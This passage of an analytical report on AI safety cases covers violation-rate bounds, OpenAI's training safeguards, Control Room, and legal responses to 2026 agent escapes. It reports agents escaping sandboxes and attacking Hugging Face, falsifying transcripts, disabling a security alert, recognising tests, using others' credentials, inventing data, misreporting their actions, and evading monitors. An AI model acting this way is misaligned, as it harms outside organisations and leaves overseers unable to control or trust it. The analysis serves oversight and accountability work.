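Suppose the company sets this objective: over a year, the purchasing agent will cost it no more than $50,000 in misdirected or wasted money. The scope is the current model, its current tools and the existing limits of 40 suppliers, $5,000 an order and 20 orders a day. The argument could rest on three claims:

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| *Containment*: the agent has no way to pay anyone outside the approved list | A full analysis of the payment service, a complete list of the agent's credentials and connections, and attempts by skilled testers to get around the service |
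| *Detection*: if a payment did go elsewhere, the company would notice and stop the agent in time | Test payments that staff plant without warning the reviewers, regular comparison with the bank's statement, and timed drills in which staff switch the agent off |
| *Conduct*: the orders that the limits allow are acceptable | Comparison of a random sample of orders with stock, market prices and what the departments asked for |

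The detection claim is a backup in case the containment claim is false. What counts as "in time" depends on how the agent gets around the payment service. If it finds a forgotten company card with a limit of $10,000 a month, checking the monthly statement would probably keep the loss below $50,000. If it gets access to the company's main bank account, even a daily check could be too slow.

Evidence about the constraints can't support the claim about the agent's conduct. Two companies could have identical payment services that work perfectly and approve every order, while one company's agent buys chairs that people need and the other's buys useless toner. An auditor who examined only the payment services would get the same results at both companies and couldn't tell which one had the good agent.

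The constraints cap the waste at $100,000 a day, or $25 million over 250 working days, which is 500 times the objective. The company could lower the cap to $50,000 a year. It would then need no evidence about the agent's conduct, since even the worst conduct would meet the objective. But a company that needs $20,000 of supplies a day would use up that allowance in two and a half days. Constraints can replace evidence about conduct only if the company can tolerate the worst behaviour they allow, and an agent with limits that tight may not be useful enough to deploy.

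### How much a clean record shows

The evidence for all three claims will often be a record in which nothing went wrong. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of trials and on how likely the company was to notice a problem.

Suppose the agent goes through *n* independent trials and the company records no violation. Let *p* be the chance that the agent commits a violation in a single trial, and let *d* be the chance that the company records a violation if one occurs. The chance that a trial produces a recorded violation is then *pd*, and the chance that *n* trials produce none is

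(1 − *pd*)ⁿ.

To find the highest violation rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, we set this expression equal to 5%. When *pd* is small, the expression is close to e^(−*npd*). Since e^(−3) is about 5%, *npd* must be about 3, which gives

upper bound on *p* ≈ 3/(*nd*).

This is a 95% upper bound. If the true rate were higher, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time.

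With 1,000 trials and perfect recording (*d* = 1), the bound is 0.3%. If the company would record only one violation in five (*d* = 0.2), it is 1.5%. For an agent that places 5,000 orders a year, those bounds allow up to 15 and 75 violations a year respectively, although the log looks the same in both cases. To reach 0.3% with the weaker recording, the company would need 5,000 trials with no recorded violations. It could also recheck the original 1,000 trials with a method that misses nothing, if it had kept enough data.

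The same formula works for the conduct claim if we count a wasteful order as a violation. Each order can cost up to $5,000, so the company can afford ten wasteful orders a year out of 5,000, or 0.2%. Reviewers who never miss a wasteful order would have to check 1,500 orders and find none wasteful. If they recognise only half of them, they would have to check 3,000 and still find none.

Testing alone cannot show that a disaster is sufficiently rare. To show that the chance is below one in ten million a year, the threshold in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, a developer would need about 30 million independent years of operation without an event. The developer therefore has to rely on an argument about what the model can do or what its constraints allow, and testing can support only parts of that argument.

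### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes the trials are independent. In July, one agent's discovery drew in hundreds of others through a shared message board. If agents can influence one another like this, running 1,000 of them at once may provide little more evidence than running one.

It also assumes that the company knows *d* and that *d* is the same for every kind of violation, when it can vary widely. AgentSpy, which records an agent's effects on a computer, detected 14 of 18 attacks in its test, so *d* was about 0.8 overall. But it missed four of at most five backdoors, so *d* for backdoors was at most 0.2, and a clean record would give much less assurance about them. People can estimate *d* by planting violations, but only for the kinds they think to plant.

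An agent may also interfere with the recording. HeadTopics' *OpenAI、AIのアライメントを測る3つの手法を解説 AIがテストを見抜く問題も* describes a case at OpenAI in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to include monitoring notices and disabled a security alert. It may only have misread the instruction, but the effect on *d* would be the same if it had meant to hide something.

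The most doubtful assumption is that the agent behaves in tests as it does in use. HeadTopics reports OpenAI's finding that more capable models recognise tests more often. If a model guesses what its testers want and adjusts its behaviour, the results may not reflect how it acts in real work. If it commits violations five times as often in use as in tests, the bound of 1.5% becomes 7.5%, and nobody can work out that factor from the test record.

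Tests can also make an agent look worse than it is, as OpenAI's bare test setup in July probably did. So a developer needs some evidence from ordinary use, however many tests it runs.

Some useful tests can't go into the formula. OpenAI also uses agents to search for situations in which a model misbehaves. These agents have found a model using another person's credentials to finish a task, and inventing replacement data without telling the user. Such searches can prove that a behaviour exists and help developers fix it, but they don't show how often it happens in use, because the agents choose situations likely to cause trouble.

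### OpenAI's guidelines for training

On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for safety cases in frontier training, which it lists among its safety publications in *Safety Systems*. They cover *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that strengthens the behaviour that earns a model high grades on the tasks it attempts. They don't cover how OpenAI's staff or customers later use a model.

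According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines are built around alignment training, containment and monitoring. These correspond fairly well to the claims about the purchasing agent:

- For containment, developers should have their strongest models attack the training environment, and every service the model could touch, to find gaps before a model in training does.
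- For detection, they should monitor runs live and store transcripts where nobody can alter them, since agents falsified some in July.
- For conduct, they should avoid rewarding a model for cheating on its tasks. They should also track how often it recognises a test, and set a level at which they will block further progress.

Another recommendation is to hide a model's written reasoning from automated graders, so that the model doesn't learn to write reasoning that misleads a monitor.

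IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers should review each safety case before training starts, and that any one of them should be able to veto the run. The reviewers might include the head of the research department, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Managers in charge of a run should also answer for its safety case in their performance reviews.

A single veto is a strong power in principle, and it would help in a case like July's, when staff who saw warning signs advised that a test could continue. But all the reviewers work for the company, and some also have to deliver the research. A veto visibly delays a run, but a manager who approves a weak safety case may never face consequences if nothing goes wrong.

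OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger thezvi doubts that the guidelines would be enough but thinks fully implementing them would be far better than current practice. This seems fair, because the guidelines cover the right kinds of evidence but don't establish how much of each would justify starting a run.

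### Which safeguards OpenAI relies on at each stage

In November 2026, OpenAI explained how it changes the balance between safeguards as a model moves from research to public use. A model has to pass a safety review before each move.

| Stage | What the model can reach | What OpenAI relies on most | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Isolated environments without live internet access | Sandboxing and monitoring | OpenAI doesn't yet have enough evidence that the model is aligned |
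| Internal deployment | More of the internet, Slack, code and internal systems | Alignment, controls on the whole system and live monitoring | Employees use the model for practical work, which requires broader access |
| External deployment | Whatever customers connect it to, including their own computers | Alignment and controls on the whole system | The model has broader access and many more users |

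During training, OpenAI can keep the model's permitted scope small because the model can practise on copies of websites. But an employee who wants the model to repair a live service has to give it access to that service. OpenAI lists data leaks and evasion of security limits among its main concerns at this stage. The conduct claim therefore matters most when the model has the broadest access, which is also when constraints support that claim least.

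In September 2026 OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of how the model behaved in internal tests. thezvi quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, telling the Wall Street Journal that the model did worse than GPT-6 Astra in two areas. It wasn't always honest with users about what it had done, and it would go ahead with a task without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools even when that might be unsafe. An agent could do both within its permitted scope, so a test of OpenAI's sandboxes would not have revealed either problem.

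OpenAI describes its approach as defence in depth, in which other layers prevent or limit the harm if one fails. How much assurance the extra layers add depends on whether they fail for separate reasons. If a sandbox and a monitor each miss one attempt in ten and their failures are unrelated, one attempt in a hundred will get past both. If the same weakness defeats both, it may still be one in ten. In July, agents gained administrator access to the systems that stored their messages, so a failure of containment also put that evidence at risk. A safety case that counts several layers needs evidence that they fail independently and that each one works.

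### The training incident of 20 September

OpenAI's new safeguards were soon tested in practice when, on 20 September 2026, an agent in training got past its network restrictions, gained limited internet access and queried an outside chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged this within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

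Stopping the agent took much longer. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, the run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were confused about whether it should have been stopped. They shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

OpenAI's August rule required staff to pause the activity if they could not dismiss a serious alert within 30 minutes. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the monitoring requirement covered all reinforcement learning with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If the rule applied to this run, OpenAI detected the problem well within its target but took about five times as long to stop the agent as the rule allowed.

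The containment claim was false again, and only half of the detection claim held, because OpenAI noticed the violation but did not act on it in time. Noticing a violation and acting on it need different evidence. A test on old transcripts can show that a monitor flags violations correctly, but only a drill or a real incident can show whether anyone can stop a live run.

OpenAI then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. Training resumed on 1 October without live internet access, and the pause was OpenAI's second in three months, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

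On 9 November OpenAI introduced a system called Control Room, which it says can cut off a research job within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Each time a job requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job may continue. Stopping a job therefore doesn't depend on the researcher's code, which changes often and may contain faults. If Control Room itself fails, the software refuses all requests.

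This resembles the reference monitor that Anderson's panel described in 1972, because every request must pass through a few uniform pieces of software. OpenAI also searches continually for models running outside the system. But Clubic's *OpenAI dévoile Control Room pour surveiller ses tests d’IA* points out that no independent body has published a check of the 35-second figure or the system's reliability.

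Control Room removes the technical part of September's delay. OpenAI lets its monitors order a stop themselves in serious cases, which would also remove the part caused by confusion, though it would cause some needless stops. In other cases a person still has to decide, and the 35 seconds start only after that decision. Software can check that a job has an approved safety case, but not whether the argument in it is good.

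### When a model becomes harder to monitor

In OpenAI's replay of the July breach, its newer monitoring raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, but no independent check of this result has been published. The next model may also be harder to monitor than the ones in the replay. OpenAI has already reported a fall in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra.

A fall in monitorability lowers *d*. Suppose a monitor would catch 80% of violations by an older model but only 40% by a newer one. If it caught none in 1,000 trials of each model, the upper bound on the violation rate would be about 0.4% for the older model and about 0.75% for the newer one. If the developer kept using 80% for the newer model instead of measuring *d* again, the bound in its safety case would be half what the evidence supports.

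Astra's fall appeared mainly when researchers told it to evade monitoring, so a developer should use at least two values of *d*, one for ordinary mistakes and one for deliberate concealment. The value for ordinary mistakes may have changed little. The value for concealment matters most if the model has a reason to hide what it does, which is also the case where developers have the fewest real examples.

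OpenAI has found that monitoring generally gets harder as models become more capable. On 30 November it proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far models may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports that the first threshold would focus on whether developers can reliably monitor a model. A company would then have to show that its monitoring was good enough before building anything more capable. Outsiders would need to be able to check this. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi reports that OpenAI has engaged assessors who will test, among other things, whether a model's reasoning would reveal an attempt to subvert safeguards.

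Even a very good monitor reads only the reasons a model writes down, and these may not be what caused its decision. A language model produces its reasoning and then its action from the same input, so the action can depend on the written reasoning but also directly on something in the input that the reasoning leaves out.

Suppose the purchasing agent reads a supplier's email that offers a gift, writes in its reasoning that paper prices will rise next week, and orders from that supplier. As in the test for advertising, the company could rerun the decision without the gift. If the agent still writes about prices but chooses another supplier, the gift influenced the choice and the stated reason was incomplete. The company could also change the reasoning to say that prices will fall. If the agent still orders the same amount, the stated reason probably had little effect.

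These tests are hard to do thoroughly, because the company has to guess which part of the input to change.

In a safety case, an agent's reasons matter mainly when the developer wants to predict what it will do in a new situation. A company can check whether last month's orders were wasteful by comparing them with stock, without knowing why the agent placed them. It may need to know why to predict next month's orders. An agent that chose a supplier because it was the cheapest will probably keep choosing well when prices change. If the agent instead chose that supplier because it was first on the list, its record would be just as good until another supplier became cheaper.

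### Changing an agent's authority as the evidence changes

A safety case usually supports a decision made at one moment, such as the decision to start a training run, but its evidence can go out of date at any time. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) proposes that software should keep widening or narrowing an agent's authority as the evidence about the agent changes.

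Shajari starts from a difference between agents and employees. An organisation can give an employee broad powers because professional duty, supervision and the fear of losing a job discourage misuse. An agent has no career to lose, and nobody can assume it will hold back when circumstances call for caution. An agent's permission to use a system is therefore not enough reason to let it do so at a given moment.

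The proposal works as follows:

1. The person or organisation responsible sets a ceiling that the agent's authority can never exceed.
2. The software collects evidence about the agent. A piece of evidence counts only if it is still valid and applies to the current situation.
3. The evidence that counts supports certain claims, such as "the agent trades safely in a calm market".
4. A policy translates the supported claims into the agent's current authority.
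5. When that authority changes, the software gives it a new version number. A checkpoint refuses any action that the software approved under an old version.

Shajari's main example is a trading agent that its operators tested in a calm market. If the market becomes turbulent, the test results are still genuine but no longer apply. The software might then lower the agent's trading limits, require a person's approval, or allow it only to make recommendations. If an order approved under version 41 is still waiting when the limits change, the checkpoint rejects it because version 42 is now in force.

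An agent that learns a new skill or gets a new model could also lose some of its authority until new evidence supports restoring it. A fixed permission would instead carry over to the changed agent automatically. OpenAI has done something similar manually. It announced that in August it held back its largest planned training run until it had more evidence of alignment. After the September incident, it resumed training with less access than before.

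Shajari tested the proposal in scripted trading scenarios with a simulated broker, and the software narrowed, restored and refused authority. The tests show that the rules can run as designed. Shajari does not claim that the rules prevent harm in general, and notes that writing a requirement into the system doesn't protect anyone if nobody can observe or enforce it.

It is harder to decide what to do when there is little evidence. Suppose the company starts the purchasing agent on two orders a day of up to $500 each, and will allow 20 a day once it can show that fewer than 1% of orders are wasteful. By the formula, this takes 300 reviewed orders without a wasteful one, or 150 working days. If reviewers recognise only half of the wasteful orders, it takes 300 working days.

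Suppose the supplier replaces the model every 60 working days, and the evidence about the old model doesn't apply to the new one. The agent will have placed only 120 orders by each replacement, enough for a bound of 2.5%, and the count then starts again. It never gets the wider authority, even if it never wastes any money. Counting the old model's record would solve this, but HeadTopics reports that OpenAI has warned that evidence which justified trust in one generation may not be enough for the next.

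The orders may also be too small to show how the agent would handle large ones. Three hundred good purchases of pens and paper give little reason to trust it with $5,000 orders for furniture. The company could test the agent on large orders in a simulation, but the company would then again be relying on the agent to behave the same way in tests as in use.

Narrowing authority requires much less evidence, since one bad order can be enough, but someone has to notice it. If the company records one violation in five, the agent will on average have committed five by the time the first one appears in the records. A policy that widened authority after a fixed number of days without a recorded violation would widen it most easily for the agents that the company observed least. The policy should count only work that someone has checked, and allow for what the checkers are likely to miss.

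When evidence is scarce, the proposal can therefore be used to reduce an agent's authority but is poorly suited to expanding it. In the early months, the company's assurance comes almost entirely from the starting limits. Two $500 orders a day can waste at most $1,000, which the company might accept without knowing anything about how the agent behaves. To justify higher limits, the company would probably have to keep one version of the model for longer or pay people to check more of its work.

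## Legal and regulatory responses to failed restrictions

Companies and regulators often permit something because they trust a particular constraint. Suppose the finance director lets the purchasing agent order without review because every payment has to go through the payment service. In August an accountant discovers that the agent has also been paying with a forgotten company card since January. Cancelling the card takes a few minutes, but three problems remain:

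- The director's reason for allowing unreviewed orders was false, so someone has to decide again whether to allow them.
- Every monthly report since January said that the agent spent at most $100,000 a day. An auditor now has to check each report against the card statements, even for months when nothing looked wrong.
- If nobody recorded who gave the agent the card details, the company can't tell whether to blame an employee, the IT department or the software supplier.

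All three problems arose in some form after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026.

### OpenAI withdraws permissions

After the breach, OpenAI paused all frontier-model work in its research clusters that could run code or use tools capable of reaching the internet. According to Help Net Security, it then built a more limited and secure way to run code, and assessed each job before letting it resume. Many jobs stayed paused until engineers had moved them to better-protected environments. In August, OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it planned to release, and held back its largest run for longer.

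OpenAI extended the pause beyond the hacking test that had gone wrong. Other jobs had relied on similar isolation, so the basis for permitting them had failed too. But the pause came only after the attack, even though OpenAI's staff had seen agents get past the isolation weeks earlier. When the constraint behind a permission fails, the permission stays in effect until someone with authority learns of the failure and withdraws it.

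The September pause also came after a constraint failed, when an agent in training gained limited internet access. But OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because of the model's conduct in tests, not because a constraint had failed.

OpenAI also decided to replace its Preparedness Framework, its rules for deciding which safeguards a dangerous ability requires. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes a complete rewrite of rules that date largely from December 2023, while Help Net Security calls it an update. The new version is meant to cover safeguards in training as well as deployment, which matters because the agents in July caused their damage during a test.

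OpenAI's separate *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company complies with Californian and European law. It commits OpenAI to writing down why it considers a model's risks acceptable, including foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". If the finance director had had a similar note, saying that unreviewed orders must stop once the agent has another way to pay, the accountant would have known what to do on finding the card. However, the framework covers OpenAI's released models and only some internal uses, so it may not have applied to the research model behind most of the July attack.

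### Checking what companies had claimed

In October the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, as the agency confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. According to an unnamed source in Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, the FTC wants documents about security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and content about privacy policies. It could then compare what the companies told customers with what their records show. Eight state attorneys general had just sued OpenAI under consumer protection law, and Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face breach in September, according to Axios.

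California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the company misled the public about how unsafe its products are (NPR, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026). According to the state, OpenAI has admitted that agents escaped its control more than 80 times in tests. OpenAI had publicly disclosed fewer cases, and outside researchers had also found fewer.

It isn't clear what the 80 incidents were. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the attorney general's office also calls the Hugging Face attack "one of at least 80 cyber incidents". But an agent can escape control without attacking anyone, for example by reaching the internet when it shouldn't and then only reading a public web page. Nobody has published a list showing how many of the 80 incidents affected other organisations, and no court has tested the allegations.

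OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It also said it had published a technical report and a separate independent one, told affected organisations, and strengthened its safeguards. The first point may be a fair complaint about the state's choice of defendant, but it doesn't address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true.

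The number of incidents a company finds is also a poor way to compare companies. Suppose two developers each lose control of their agents 100 times. One searches its old records thoroughly and finds 80 cases, while the other hardly looks and finds 20. The second will appear four times as safe. If courts and regulators punish a company for the number of incidents it finds, they give it a reason to look less carefully. They could instead ask how each company searched and what proportion of incidents planted as a test its search would find.

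European regulators also had trouble getting a count of incidents. In ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, says the companies had sent incident reports but the Commission still had no overall picture. She says this was partly because the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. On 6 November its AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents there had been and which had occurred in Europe.

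### Responsibility when one company holds the records

Nobody disputes that OpenAI ran the agents that attacked Hugging Face. Outsiders have a harder time establishing who at OpenAI knew that agents were escaping, when they knew, and whether they could have stopped the test. OpenAI stored a great deal of evidence, so the main obstacle in this case is getting access to it.

California says in its complaint that OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The attorney general's office also says that OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions about the 80 incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and will continue to do so.

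California is relying on general law in its case against OpenAI. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, the state argues that inadequate safeguards violated consumer protection law and created a public nuisance. It wants financial penalties and court-ordered changes to OpenAI's practices. Such a lawsuit doesn't need a statute about AI agents, but without one, a court has no detailed standard for how well a developer should contain an agent. US securities regulators had a detailed standard for trading software when they charged Knight Capital.

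Records also help only if someone can use them to demand an answer. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, propose following a single action through seven stages: permission, action, trace, checkpoint, validation, recovery and contestation. The last means that an affected person can challenge the action and get it reviewed. They then examined 63 public papers and documents to see which parts of this chain were clearly visible:

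| Part of the chain | Documents that show it clearly, out of 63 |
|---|---|
| Access to tools | 40 |
| Records of activity | 37 |
| Where someone can intervene | 6 |
| Checking independent of the agent | 4 |
| Recovery from a wrong action | 2 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 |

The sample leans towards detailed documents, and companies may have controls they don't describe publicly. Still, the gap is large, and the Medicare case is consistent with it. OpenAI had a trace of what its agent did on the portal, but Services Australia didn't know about the action for 83 days and so couldn't challenge it. Shi and DiFranzo argue that observability can replace accountability if it leaves users to find mistakes too late to intervene.

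### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is a voluntary agreement, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. The company monitors its models in training and deployment, and makes sure that they don't hack or enter other systems in unintended ways.
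2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that someone fixes any problem it finds.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator checks the controls as well.
4. A committee of independent board members receives reports from both.

This structure would address several of OpenAI's failures. In July, for example, an internal team with the power to insist on repairs might have kept the tests from restarting so soon. But the accord doesn't specify a common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose who checks it and how. A company would comply whether its auditor spent a month attacking its sandboxes or a day reading its policies.

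### Four outside assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI cited the accord in November when it announced agreements with four research organisations that will examine its models and safeguards. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says that, depending on the task, assessors may see versions of models saved during training, source code, training data, monitoring systems and technical documents. They can also talk to researchers. The four agreements differ a good deal:

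| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether safeguards would detect this | Four months, with a team of six |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, although METR proposed a broad survey |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results about internal-only models |
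| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will also publish findings |

Apollo's work best fits this autumn's problems. Apollo's agreement, as quoted by thezvi, lists four claims to test: training did not reward models for subverting oversight, strong tests don't bring out such behaviour, models have not attempted it during internal use, and a model's reasoning would reveal it. If an assessor found the first three true but the last false, OpenAI would have less reason to trust the finding about internal use, because its monitors might have missed attempts.

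thezvi points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. In September, staff took two and a half hours to stop a training run. An assessor who examined only models would not discover this delay.

### What each response asks for

| Response | Force | Tighter limits | Better records | Outside access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's pauses and new framework | The company's own decision | Stronger isolation, fewer standing permissions | Better security logs and wider live monitoring | None |
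| FTC subpoenas | Legally binding | None so far | Existing documents | The FTC sees the documents |
| California's lawsuit | Depends on the court | Changes to OpenAI's practices | Answers about the 80 incidents, through the state's investigation | The state sees the answers |
| White House accord | Voluntary | Controls against unintended access | Internal monitoring and reports to the board | An auditor whom the company chooses |
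| Assessor agreements | By agreement with OpenAI | None directly | Published reports | Agreed models, documents and staff |
| EU information requests | Legally binding | None so far | The number, type and location of incidents | The AI Office sees the answers and can later test models itself |

By the end of November, only OpenAI itself had clearly tightened the limits on its agents. Governments had mostly asked for information. It was reasonable to do that first, since a regulator that doesn't know how the agents escaped can't say which limits would have stopped them. But until the inquiries finish, the strength of the limits depends on OpenAI, whose earlier limits failed.

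### The EU AI Act's articles on high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the logging, human oversight and use of *high-risk* AI systems. These include AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring or credit scoring, and AI that serves as a safety component in regulated products, such as lifts. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but a law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for products.

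The postponement made no difference to the incidents of 2026, because the listed purposes do not include hacking tests or searches for health statistics. They do not include buying office supplies either. If the company also used an agent to rank job applicants, that agent would be high-risk, even if it had far fewer tools than the purchasing agent. The Act classifies these systems mainly by what people use them for, so an agent that can do a lot of damage through its tools may fall outside the high-risk category.

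It is still worth asking what these articles would have changed if they had applied:

- Article 12 requires that a system can automatically record events, including those that help to identify risks. OpenAI already had records of the Hugging Face attack and the Medicare access. Its problem was that nobody read them in time, and Article 12 alone would not have changed that.
- Article 14 requires designers to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to notice unexpected behaviour, override the system and stop it. July's tests would probably have failed this requirement, because OpenAI ran them without the monitors that read a model's reasoning. September's training run might have failed it too, because the automatic stop did not work.
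- Article 26 covers *deployers*, the organisations that use a system. They must assign oversight to competent people with the necessary authority, monitor the system, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. Under this article, the OpenAI staff who let the test continue in June would have had to stop it if they had recognised the risk.

Article 26 also requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. Logs kept that long would still have existed when OpenAI found the Medicare access, which it did within 54 days. But if the purchasing agent's company kept its logs for only six months, the January records would be gone by the time the accountant found the card in August. The auditor could not then recheck the January report against the agent's logs, and would have to rely on the bank having kept the card statement.

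None of the three articles sets a minimum strength for constraints. They would have improved OpenAI's chances of noticing and stopping the July attack, but a company could comply with all three and still run its agents behind a weak boundary.

### The rules for general-purpose models

Another part of the Act does apply to companies such as OpenAI. It covers *general-purpose* models, which can do many kinds of task, and requires developers of the most capable ones to assess and reduce serious risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that the AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026, three weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 29 August. If a company's answers are insufficient, the office can evaluate the model itself.

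Lawyers disagree about whether the EU rules cover a model that a company is still testing. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that some argue the rules cover only models already on the market. A Commission official replies that the Commission won't apply the rules to the testing phase, but that they do apply once a model escapes from a test and affects the EU market.

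On that reading, a developer wouldn't know whether the Act covered its test until the containment had failed. A rule that applies only then can't require adequate containment beforehand, though it can punish a developer whose containment was poor. The argument may also lead to different conclusions about different agents in the same attack, because a few ran on a publicly available model and the rest on an internal one.

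Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expect the European Commission to open formal proceedings in December or January. They say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

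### Reporting serious incidents

Incident-reporting laws could shorten delays like the one in the Medicare case, though perhaps by less than their deadlines suggest. Article 73 of the AI Act generally gives providers of high-risk systems 15 days to report a serious incident, with shorter deadlines for deaths and for disruption of critical infrastructure. Providers may send an incomplete report first and complete it later. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay".

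California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to report a *critical safety incident* to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours.

A 15-day limit would have shortened the 29 days or more that OpenAI waited after discovering the Medicare access. It would not have shortened the first 54 days, because the period starts only when the company discovers the incident. A company that never reads its logs therefore doesn't have to report an incident unless it learns of it from someone else. OpenAI's framework lists notices from regulators or the press among the ways it may learn of one.

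Both laws also set a high threshold for reporting. The EU's definition of a serious incident covers death, serious damage to health or property, disruption of critical infrastructure, and violations of fundamental rights. In California, losing control of a model is reportable if it causes death or injury. A model's deception of its developer to get around controls is reportable only if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Medicare access probably met neither law's definition. If none of the 80 incidents in California's lawsuit injured anyone, most may not have been reportable either.

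A near miss can show that a constraint doesn't work. The agents' first escapes in May caused no known harm, but a report on them could have led someone to question the isolation two months before the attack. Regulators could require developers to file a short notice whenever an agent gets past a constraint they had relied on, regardless of harm. This would produce many trivial reports, and companies might define their constraints more loosely to avoid filing them.

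Reports under these laws go to regulators, so the affected organisation may learn nothing from a report unless the regulator passes it on. Services Australia needed to hear from OpenAI directly so that it could repair its portal and change its passwords.

### Records as surveillance of workers

A full record of what an agent does also contains information about the people who use it. If an employee with a wrist injury asks the purchasing agent for a special keyboard, the log may contain the request, the reason and the time. A manager could use such logs to see who works slowly or has health problems. Shi and DiFranzo cite research by Chappidi and colleagues, which found that record-keeping for accountability can raise surveillance concerns and provoke resistance. Employees who feel watched might also move to tools that the company doesn't record, which would leave it with worse records.

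Shi and DiFranzo suggest giving each reader a different view of the same record, linked by one identifier for each action. An auditor could see that the keyboard went to an approved supplier for a permitted price without seeing who asked for it. If the auditor found something wrong, a second person could approve opening the full entry. Article 26 requires employers to tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at work. This protection is weaker because workers who know about the logging can object to it but may not be able to stop it.

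Monitoring agents conflicts least with privacy when it doesn't expose anyone's private work. The most important records in 2026 came from models in training and testing, and OpenAI could have monitored those agents closely without learning much about any employee.

### Oversight as a formality

A company can satisfy a rule on human oversight by having someone approve everything. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approval can produce habit, fatigue and superficial consent, much as developers described skimming permission requests. When someone approves without reading, it can also become less clear who is responsible. If the purchasing agent wastes $50,000, the company can blame the clerk who clicked "approve" 20 times a day, even though the clerk could not realistically have checked each order.

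The usual response is to ask people about fewer, better-chosen actions. Shi and DiFranzo propose checkpoints before actions that are hard to undo, are very uncertain, or affect people other than the user. Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

Neither measure shows whether the overseer is paying attention, but a company can test that. It could plant 20 bad orders over a year and count how many the clerk refuses. If the clerk refuses eight, the approval step stops about 40% of such orders, and the company has no basis for claiming a higher rate. A regulator could ask for that figure instead of asking whether a person was involved.

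### Assessors who depend on the company

OpenAI decides most of what its assessors can see. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) says the company often approves the research teams' members and chooses which staff they can speak to. The company can also withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics make the same complaint.

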